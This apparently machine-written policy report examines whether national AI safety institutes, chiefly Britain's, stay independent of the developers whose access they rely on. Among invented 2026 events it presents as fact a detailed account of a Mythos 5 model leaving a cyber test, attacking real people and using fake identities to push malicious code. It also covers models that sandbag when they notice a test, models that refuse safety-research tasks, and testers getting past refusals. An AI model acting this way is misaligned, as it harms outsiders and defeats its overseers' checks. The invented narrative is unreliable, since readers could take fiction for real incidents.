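# The independence of small national AI safety institutes that rely on company access

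## What a national AI safety institute needs from the companies it tests

A national AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without any power to regulate them. Some use "security" or another term in their names, and in the European Union the AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this work. These bodies focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build those models and run them on their own servers, so an institute in Tokyo or Canberra that wants to examine one before its public release has to ask the developer.

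Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, eight major developers agreed to let the British institute check their products before launch, but by late 2024 the institute had run into trouble getting access to them. More governments committed to institutes at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, later traced his country's institute to that summit in remarks the Australian Government published.

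In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for a minister, lists its ten members: Canada, the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes too, according to a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, whose author held a Google Public Policy Fellowship.

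Most of these bodies can advise a company but cannot order it to hand anything over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to compel developers to share models and relies on their goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. Ayres told a Senate committee that Australia's institute would give advice and would not act as a regulator, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. Part of the reason is probably that an advisory body is quicker to set up. A minister can create and fund a unit inside an existing department without a new law, but a power to demand documents or impose fines needs a statute. Most of the companies are also based in another country. The EU and South Korea, by contrast, have written access into law.

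In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science committee, then wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. The House of Commons published the letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

### Four things to get from a developer

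An institute may depend on a developer for the model, for computing power, for expert staff and for permission to publish.

An institute usually gets access to a model through an agreement that sets out what the developer will show, when and on what conditions. This is often a memorandum with no legal force. In August 2024 the American institute signed two early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to receive major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the standards agency to which the institute belongs. The British institute has reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, CEPA reports. A developer's willingness may not be enough to secure access. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from British testers,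 who regained access after 17 days.

Testing also takes compute, the computing power needed to run a model. An institute can't run a closed model on its own machines, so every query goes through the developer's servers, and the institute either pays for it or receives usage credits. Tests in which a model works on a task for hours become expensive when repeated hundreds of times, and a developer that waives the charge is subsidising the institute that tests it.

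Company contributions to public bodies can be large. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab is separate from the safety institute, and its purpose is not to examine developers. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The government will provide £100 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic will together supply up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If those figures hold, as much as two thirds of the lab's backing comes from two companies whose models another part of the same government tests. The safety institute has a smaller tie of this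 kind. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The people who know how to test a frontier model mostly learned at the companies that build them. Alumni of OpenAI and Google staff the British institute, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CEPA credits this hiring with building trust between the institute and the developers. That trust is an advantage, but it might also be how capture begins, with the overseer drifting towards the interests of those it oversees. Governments pay less than the companies do, so staff may expect to go back. Onwurah raised a similar case in her letter. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser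 to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency that backs the Alignment Project. She called that a clear conflict of interest and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal.

Publication is the least visible of the four. An access agreement may contain a publication constraint, which is any term that lets the developer review, delay, redact or block what the institute publishes. Some constraints are reasonable, such as withholding the details of a vulnerability until it is fixed. According to CEPA, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. But a clause broad enough to cover such details may also let the developer block an embarrassing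 test score.

### Levels of access

An institute's access to a model may be very limited. Levels of access range roughly from shallow to deep, but developers can mix them. For instance, a developer might let an institute see a model's reasoning but not retrain the model.

Anyone, including an institute, can test a public product with an ordinary account and no agreement with the company. This can show how the finished service responds to users and whether known tricks get round its refusals, but only after the model has been released to the public. The terms of service may also forbid the more interesting attacks.

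Early access through an interface lets the tester test a model before release, which is the basic form of pre-deployment testing. The tester's own software sends queries to the model and collects the answers, which makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, or to give the model tools and a simulated computer network to attack. The developer can still fix faults found at this stage, as with GPT-5.

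Testers can measure a model's dangerous knowledge directly if the company gives them a version with reduced safeguards. The Star describes four experts at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm to get past the refusal. That approach measures how strong the safeguards are, but it shows much less about what the model could do for someone who had got past them, because a model can refuse whether or not it has the dangerous knowledge. If the model would be a poor guide to making a weapon, weak safeguards matter less.

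Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can help an institute explain a test result. Weatherall (2026) notes in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that in some experiments AI systems have detected a test and underperformed on it. A low score on a hacking test could therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that it held back, and an institute can't tell which from the score alone. If the model wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like an evaluation, that would be a strong hint that it held back. The evidence is imperfect, because the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

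Fine-tuning means training the model further on data that the tester chooses. It can reveal abilities that no prompt does. For example, a model that performs below its ability on a task may stop doing so after training on some correct solutions. Testers can also use fine-tuning to learn how little it could cost someone to remove the safeguards, which is a practical concern when a developer sells fine-tuning to customers.

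The weights are a model's trained parameters. A tester who holds them can record what happens inside the model as it runs, and change parts of it to see the effect. The developer can no longer see the test questions, substitute another version of the model or end the test halfway. Few developers would agree to this, because anyone who obtained a leaked copy could use the product without their permission, possibly to cause harm. A small institute would also need hardware and security that it may not have.

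Any institute can get the deepest level of access to open-weight models without asking, because their developers publish the parameters. These models are the natural fallback for an institute with no company agreements, but they trail the frontier. The British AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models are catching up, at least in cybersecurity. But an institute that can test only these models will still see new hacking abilities months after closed models acquire them.

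Announcements of agreements seldom make clear which level they mean. NIST's 2024 statement promised "access to major new models" and left it there.

### Formal independence and independence in practice

A lawyer can check an institute's formal independence by looking at whether a statute protects it, who sets its budget, and who appoints its leaders. On these points the institutes are ordinary parts of government. The British one describes itself as a directorate of a ministry. The prime minister and the AI minister put their names to the September 2026 announcement of its vice-chair, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Canada's and Australia's institutes sit in their industry departments. Japan's secretariat sits inside an existing technology agency and takes its directives from the Cabinet Office and other ministries. In its *National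 Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute complains of many-layered governance that makes quick responses difficult.

None of this makes an institute formally dependent on a developer, since taxpayers cover its core budget and the government chooses its leaders. In practice, its independence depends on whether its staff can choose which model to test and how, get enough time and access to test it properly, and publish the result. Even an institute with its own statute and a guaranteed budget could do none of this if no developer gave it a model. Dudley-Nicholson reports that Ayres, questioned about the Australian institute, said he had no apprehensions about his department's capacity to give him "frank and fearless advice". That addresses the worry about ministers' influence but not the worry about companies'.

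### Staff and budgets

An institute's size affects how much it can do without help. The staff numbers below are the Japan AI Safety Institute's approximate counts for itself and its counterparts. A dash means no figure.

| Institute | Staff, March 2026 | Budget | Date of budget figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 200 | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30; a further £120m announced later | October 2025; October 2026 |
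| United States | about 60 | – | – |
| EU AI Office | about 60 | – | – |
| Japan | about 30, including part-time | – | – |
| Canada | – | C$50m over five years | November 2024 |
| Australia | – | A$29.8m over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9m a year | December 2025 |
| Singapore | – | about A$11m a year (unofficial) | July 2026 |

The British plan comes from the science ministry, DSIT (2025), which calls its figures a guide and says it may move money between programmes. Hürriyet Daily News reported the extra £120 million without saying how many years it covers. Canada's figure is from the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The only figure for Singapore is Weatherall's estimate. Japan's cabinet decided in December 2025 to roughly double its institute's staff, though the institute says a shortage of specialists and limits on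 civil service pay make hiring hard.

Sources give three figures for the budget of Australia's institute. The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* gives the official figure of A$29.8 million over four years, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeated in a table for the Senate, *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Dudley-Nicholson gives A$29.9 million, probably because of rounding, since the rounded yearly amounts in the budget papers (A$3.6, 10.5, 7.8 and 8.0 million) add up to that total. Weatherall's figure of A$29.4 million matches neither document and looks like a mistake.

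Weatherall puts OpenAI's spending on research and development in 2025 at US$19 billion. Britain's £60 million a year, by far the largest regular budget in the table, is less than 0.5% of that.

### How findings can soften without a threat

Suppose an institute has a result that would hurt a developer. Let B be what the institute gains by publishing it: the public is better informed, and the institute earns a name for candour. Let V be the value to the institute of all its future access to that developer's models, and let p be the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing that access. Publishing then pays only if

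B > p × V

If an institute gains 10 from publishing a report (B) and values continued access to the developer's models at 200 in the same unit (V), publishing has no net benefit once the chance of losing access as a result (p) reaches 5 per cent. V is usually large compared with B because it covers every model the developer will ever release, while B comes from one report.

Fear of retaliation can put pressure on an institute even if no one threatens it. The pressure depends on how likely the institute's staff think retaliation is, and they can make that guess without hearing from the developer, who may have no intention of retaliating.

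Outright silence is also not the likeliest outcome. Usually the institute can publish a milder version, with a smaller benefit b and a smaller risk q. The full version beats the milder one only if

B − b > (p − q) × V

If B = 10, b = 7, p = 8 per cent, q = 1 per cent and V = 100, the full report is worth B − pV = 2 to the institute, which is better than saying nothing, but the milder report is worth b − qV = 6. So an institute that would never withhold a result may still use milder wording or leave out the comparison with a rival's model. Outsiders would find this very hard to spot.

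Withholding or softening results is less attractive to an institute than the calculation implies, because scientists have professional pride and the institute would be badly damaged if a suppressed result leaked. Developers also have a reason not to shut out a respected tester, since people will ask why, and this lowers p, the probability that they do so.

The British record shows that an institute can publish alarming results and keep its access, but it hardly tests the inequality. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body with access to assess it. Within a week the institute warned publicly that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, as CEPA recounts. The warning supported what Anthropic was already saying, so p must have been close to zero. The GPT-5 vulnerabilities did OpenAI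 little harm once it had fixed them. In November 2026 the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), but it didn't single out any company. A bad result that the developer disputes, about a model it is about to sell, would be a better test.

A small institute is worse off on every term. V is the value of access minus the value of the best alternative. If Britain lost one of its four agreements, it would still have three, but an institute with a single memorandum would be left with the public product, open-weight models and whatever it could learn from joint tests with other institutes. Canada has a memorandum with a domestic developer, Cohere, but that is no substitute for access to the strongest American models. The value of p is probably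 higher for a small institute because its endorsement carries less weight abroad, so a developer gives up less by dropping it. B is likely to be lower because fewer people read what a team of thirty publishes.

Two things could weaken an institute's incentive to be polite to the companies it tests. The first is a legal right to access, which would bring p close to zero, provided the law also covered the depth of access. The second is an expectation of losing access anyway, for reasons unconnected with the institute's findings, such as a decision in Washington. This is less welcome, but it shrinks V, so the institute has less to protect by being polite.

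## Britain: testing before release with the developers' consent

In 2023, eight developers promised to let Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) check their products, but they had no legal obligation to do so and the promise didn't define a check. A developer could keep it by giving testers access to a model the day before release, or by giving them the same chat window that customers would get. Given such loose terms, the access problems that The Logic described a year later are unsurprising.

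Some of the early progress came through the American institute. When it signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, NIST announced that the institute would give both companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart. The two institutes published joint results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December, in both cases after the model had gone on sale. They tested how far each model could help with biology, hacking and software development, and they also tried to break Claude's safeguards.

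Britain probably gained from this partnership, since a developer that wants good relations with its own government has a reason to give that government's closest partner access. But the partnership also gave Washington influence over British access, and the White House used that influence in September 2026.

By then pre-deployment testing had become routine. According to CEPA, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its operations centre on access to the most advanced models before release.

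### What the published agreements promise

The science ministry, DSIT, signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 13 February 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about a page long and mostly concerns the use of Anthropic's models in public services, science and the wider economy. In the one sentence about the institute, the ministry and the company undertake to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to reduce those risks.

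The memorandum does not commit Anthropic to show the institute a model before release, and it sets no level of access or minimum testing period. It also has no clause on publication, so it neither guarantees the institute's right to publish nor gives Anthropic a right to object. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, but it is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so a confidentiality contract or a fuller testing agreement could exist alongside it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the memorandum alone whether Anthropic can delay a report by the institute.

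OpenAI's memorandum followed in July 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with the aim of partnerships that speed up economic growth, and OpenAI (2025) announced it as a way to unlock "economic and societal benefits". MLex's *OpenAI, UK sign strategic partnership for AI infrastructure, security, justice* (2025) describes the institute's part as an exchange of information, which could mean anything from early access to a model to a regular meeting. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner on AI Infrastructure and Deployment* reports that this memorandum is also voluntary and has no legal force.

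UK AISI has what it calls "a new research MOU" with Google DeepMind, which expands an existing partnership. A company can offer research collaboration without early access to its models, or vice versa, but CEPA reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all shared frontier models with the institute before deployment.

So the institute gets more in practice than the Anthropic memorandum provides for, and perhaps more than the other memorandums do. That is to the developers' credit, but it also means Anthropic could stop giving the institute early access to models without breaching the memorandum.

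### A test from arrival to publication

The best-documented British test is a cybersecurity evaluation from July 2026, which the institute had to describe in detail because it went wrong. It was meant to compare an old test network with a new one, not to check a single model before launch, but the institute says the set-up was standard for its cyber testing at the time. Other tests show the stages that this one lacked.

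The developer first gives UK AISI access to the model. In July the institute's staff ran models with the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking, switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute can disable them as "a trusted testing partner". Its researchers can also read a model's full written reasoning. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), they had both kinds of access to eight recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This level of access ranks well above an ordinary account and below fine-tuning or holding the weights.

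The institute may receive an unfinished version of a model. In May 2026 it reported on a newer checkpoint (a snapshot taken during development) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a month after it had tested the first. If a developer keeps training a model after the institute has finished testing, the results apply to a slightly different version from the one the public gets.

The time available for testing varies, and the Anthropic memorandum guarantees none. The institute published its first evaluation of Mythos within about a week of getting access, which suggests that staff prepare the tests in advance and run them as soon as a model arrives. A short window mostly reduces precision. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the May checkpoint completed a simulated network called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and another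 called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. If the attempts are independent, 6 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate of about 26 to 88 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 3 in 10 with a rate of 7 to 65 per cent. Getting 60 successes in 100 attempts would narrow the first range to about 50 to 70 per cent, but running that many attempts takes ten times the computing.

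The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works alone over many steps inside a virtual machine that isolates it from the institute's other systems. A long attempt exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, from which the model continues. In July the institute tested seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs in total.

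Other teams look for ways round a model's safeguards or study how it behaves. In April 2026, the institute's researchers published a case study testing whether four Claude models would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants. The researchers confirmed no instance of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with safety-relevant tasks, according to a summary on the website Nexairi Mentis.

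The institute then gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5 vulnerabilities.

The developer publishes a system card at release, which may include a passage on outside tests. The developer writes the card and decides how much space to give the institute's results and what context to present them in, so someone who reads only the card learns only what the developer chose to include.

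The institute's own publications are the check on that. They may appear quickly, as with Mythos, or long after the sales decision. For example, the April 2026 case study covers a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic had released in November 2025.

### Who can hold back a result

Developers have reasons to keep a British finding private, and ministers may too, if they see it as a matter of national security. Ministers also have authority over the institute that no developer has.

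The institute has published one set of access terms in some detail. While investigating the July incident, it and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse the complete transcripts, which held real people's names and messages as well as the model's private reasoning. A larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the complete transcripts. The terms don't cover who may approve or delay a report.

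Openness about methods is easier to verify. The institute built Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models, and several other national institutes use it, including the American one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Anyone can rerun a published test on a public model and compare the scores, but not on an unreleased model or one with its filters off. The results that depend most on the developer's goodwill are therefore the hardest to reproduce.

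The total of more than 30 models tested doesn't help an outsider much either, because a test without a published report leaves no public record. Outsiders can see that the institute sometimes publishes unwelcome results, but not how often it leaves them unpublished.

### Staff and computing power

UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of the developers. Jade Leung, its vice-chair, worked at OpenAI before she joined. A writer for CEPA says the institute "poached" people from DeepMind, which also has its headquarters in London. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the recruits came despite lower salaries.

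Movement in the other direction is harder to trace. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco, according to CEPA. Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic, which Chi Onwurah raised in her letter, is the most prominent case, but he came from the prime minister's office and ARIA. A list of the institute's former staff and their new employers would be far better evidence than either case.

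Civil service rules offer some protection against conflicts of interest. The institute's employees are civil servants, so under the government's Business Appointment Rules they must seek approval for certain outside jobs for up to two years after they leave, depending on seniority. Such rules can delay a move or forbid lobbying for a time, but they do little about an employee who would rather not annoy a developer now because they hope to work there in five years. The institute could also lend staff to its American counterpart. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, the two governments plan an exchange of talent between their institutes, which would give staff experience of frontier testing without working for a developer.

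We can only guess how these moves affect the institute's findings. Someone who has left OpenAI may feel loyal to old colleagues, or may have left because of doubts about the company. Former employees can also guess which internal versions of a model exist and tell when a company's technical excuse is poor. An institute without them would depend more on what developers chose to explain.

Britain's institute has better access to computing power than most of its counterparts. In 2023 the government promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The institute can use these machines to run open-weight models, train its own monitoring tools and do research that no company needs to approve. But more computing power would not give it access to closed models.

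### The dispute over Mythos 5

In October 2026 the institute and Anthropic published separate accounts of the same failure and disagreed about part of it. These accounts are the best available evidence on whether dependence on company access has made the institute timid.

During the July test, models left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in their combined 44 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the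 code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute discovered the problem on 28 July and published its report on 4 August, naming both models and both companies. It also admitted that its staff had left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and that a mistake in the instructions for some runs had made the task look impossible within the rules. The institute added that this mistake did not fully explain the behaviour, because the model sometimes went out of scope even with correct instructions.

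The institute would therefore look better if the fault lay mainly in the model, and Anthropic if it lay mainly in the test. In a statement from late August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic noted that the model had deliberately been given internet access and had run without its cyber safeguards, but the institute had already said both things. The institute has also shared the transcripts with METR, a non-profit American evaluator, for an independent review, which is sensible because it is investigating an accident it helped to cause.

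For the October study, the institute's researchers recreated the incident with a simulator that had no internet connection. They stopped the original run just before the attack, edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from, and let it continue. The edits added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet after about four edits, when the researchers asked it directly, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

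Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often claimed on poor grounds that its target was simulated, and the bad arguments they found all supported the conclusion that let it finish the task.

The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Each scenario gave a model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code.

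| Model | Developer | Runs reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute's researchers did not go that far. The newer models were much more likely to notice that someone was testing their alignment, or whether they would keep to the limits people had set, and a model that notices this may behave well only because it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of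 samples. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it recognised an alignment test 45 per cent of the time.

A rough calculation shows what each explanation requires. Suppose that training changed nothing, so that Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did. If u is the share of runs without suspicion, then

0.60 × u = 0.003

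which gives u = 0.005. Mythos 5.1 would have had to see through the test in 99.5 per cent of runs. If it saw through only 90 per cent, its attack rate in the rest would be 3 per cent, a twentieth of its predecessor's, and something besides suspicion would have to account for the fall.

That seems to favour Anthropic, but the calculation assumes that suspicion is spread evenly across the scenarios. Suspicion may be more common in scenarios that offer a tempting route to an outside target, since those may also look most like tests. If Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in almost exactly the 60 per cent of runs where it would otherwise have attacked, suspicion could explain the whole fall. Written reasoning can't rule this out, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

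The recreated incident also gives reason to doubt that training solved the problem. Each model took over an attack already in progress, and all except Opus 5.5, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, frequently continued it. (The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it too often treated the environment as simulated.) Newer models may have become less likely to start an attack without becoming much less likely to continue one. Even the zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than it looks, because that model mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back.

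eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found an improvement of a different size in a separate set of simulations, with severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of Mythos 5.1 runs, against roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. These scenarios differ from the institute's, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, Anthropic's test gave the newer model a much worse score than the institute's did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the institute flatters the company or that the company hides bad results.

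Better measurements of test awareness would help. Anthropic examines its models' internal states as well as their words, and by its measure awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, as the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The institute's researchers write that they lack the information about training they would need for a confident explanation. The answer lies partly in records that Anthropic keeps, so the institute could not settle the question even by reading everything Mythos 5 wrote.

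The episode is a better test of the institute's independence than the GPT-5 vulnerabilities or the first Mythos warning. The institute needs access from Anthropic, but it published a table in which Anthropic had the worst figure. It also declined to credit Anthropic's newer models with better alignment while the company was selling them, less than two weeks after the institute had regained early access to American models. An institute afraid of losing access would probably have left the question of test awareness to a footnote.

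But Anthropic didn't contest the main facts, had already disclosed similar incidents of its own, and offered its explanation cautiously. The two teams also shared and discussed their findings before publishing on the same day. The institute has shown that it can disagree with a cooperative developer about interpretation, but nobody has yet seen it publish a result that a developer was trying to stop.

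### Whether consent buys depth or caution

The case for voluntary cooperation starts with the access the institute already has. Developers have let it switch off their filters and read their models' full reasoning. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes "deep system access" that Anthropic and OpenAI provided in 2025 as part of voluntary work on their safeguards. A law has to list what a company must hand over, and a company that resents the law may hand over nothing more. The list would also go out of date quickly. A statute drafted in 2023 would probably not have mentioned written reasoning, because models that reason at length before answering only reached the public in late 2024.

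In return for access, developers get testers who find flaws before customers or criminals do and who can draw on national security information that the companies lack, as CEPA notes. For example, a biologist with a security clearance can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous without telling the company why. This testing goes better when the company's engineers want it to succeed and help when the test software breaks.

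UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and will instead contribute expertise to shared standards. Supporters can read this as good sense from a body that depends on trust. But an institute afraid of losing access would write the same thing, so the statement is weak evidence for either view.

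A law could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more, which weakens the argument from depth. Whether they would still offer more depends on why they give deep access now. If developers give it because they value the results, a legal minimum should change little. If they give it partly to keep legislation away, a law might reduce that access, but in that case the access is a bargaining move and could end anyway once the threat of legislation fades.

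Because testing requires the developer's consent, the developer can also stop it unilaterally. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents while it tightened containment and monitoring, according to eWeek. That was a reasonable response to models that had attacked real systems, but a developer with worse motives could make the same decision and give the same reason.

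The worry about caution applies to the institute's parent ministry, DSIT, as well as to its own staff, because the ministry wants other things from the same companies. DSIT signed the memoranda on growth and public services. According to Anthropic, DSIT later selected it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. When OpenAI signed its memorandum, Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised the worry that regulators who depend on a company's tools will be more likely to favour it. The institute isn't a regulator, but it answers to ministers who have reasons, as customers and investors, to keep these companies happy.

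In February 2025 the government announced the Anthropic deal and, at about the same time, moved the institute's focus from "safety" towards security, and the timing fed this suspicion. Meyer (2025) reported the two together in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* but called them separate. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the change, and a company that advertises its concern for safety had no obvious reason to want it.

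If dependence does make the institute cautious, the effect is more likely to show in its choice of work than in altered figures. A manager with a crowded schedule might put off a test that a developer dislikes, or accept a short testing period without complaint because another model is due next month. Each decision would have an innocent explanation. The July incident didn't depend on such choices, because nobody chose to look for it. A security alarm went off, real people had received the messages, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, had to be told. Its publication is better evidence of the institute's candour in an emergency than of how it routinely chooses what to test.

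## Britain without early access, September and October 2026

### The summer export ban

In June 2026 the American government began to decide which foreigners could use the strongest American models. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to show certain models to US agencies before any other partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. The preview is voluntary and begins 30 days before a broader release, and the order bars it from becoming a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

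A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters against dangerous requests in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to organisations Anthropic had vetted. Before the launch, the British institute, the US government and some outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said, according to Quartz, that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request.

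On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. As RUSI explains, Lutnick cited technologies essential to national security, and the government and Anthropic also disagreed about how serious one reported jailbreak was. Anthropic then cut off every customer because sorting them by nationality would have been difficult.

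Taken literally, the order also covered the British institute's staff. It's unclear whether the US government made an exception for them, but they had access to Mythos 5 in July, when the model went outside their cyber test and attacked real people.

The government eased the ban after two weeks. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to the company's statement in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. Anthropic later announced that the government had lifted the export controls.

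OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. A day before the ban eased, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later made the request about Britain. Axios relied on a single unnamed source.

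In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government now had to approve the lists of organisations that got early access to both companies' cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this report and added that the White House called participation voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quoted an unnamed official as saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

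On 4 August the administration met the companies to settle how it would review new models for security risks before release.

### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations only

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general sale. Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to bring it to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

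The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both describe this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Other outside groups did test the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) credits METR with tests of how far the model could automate AI research.

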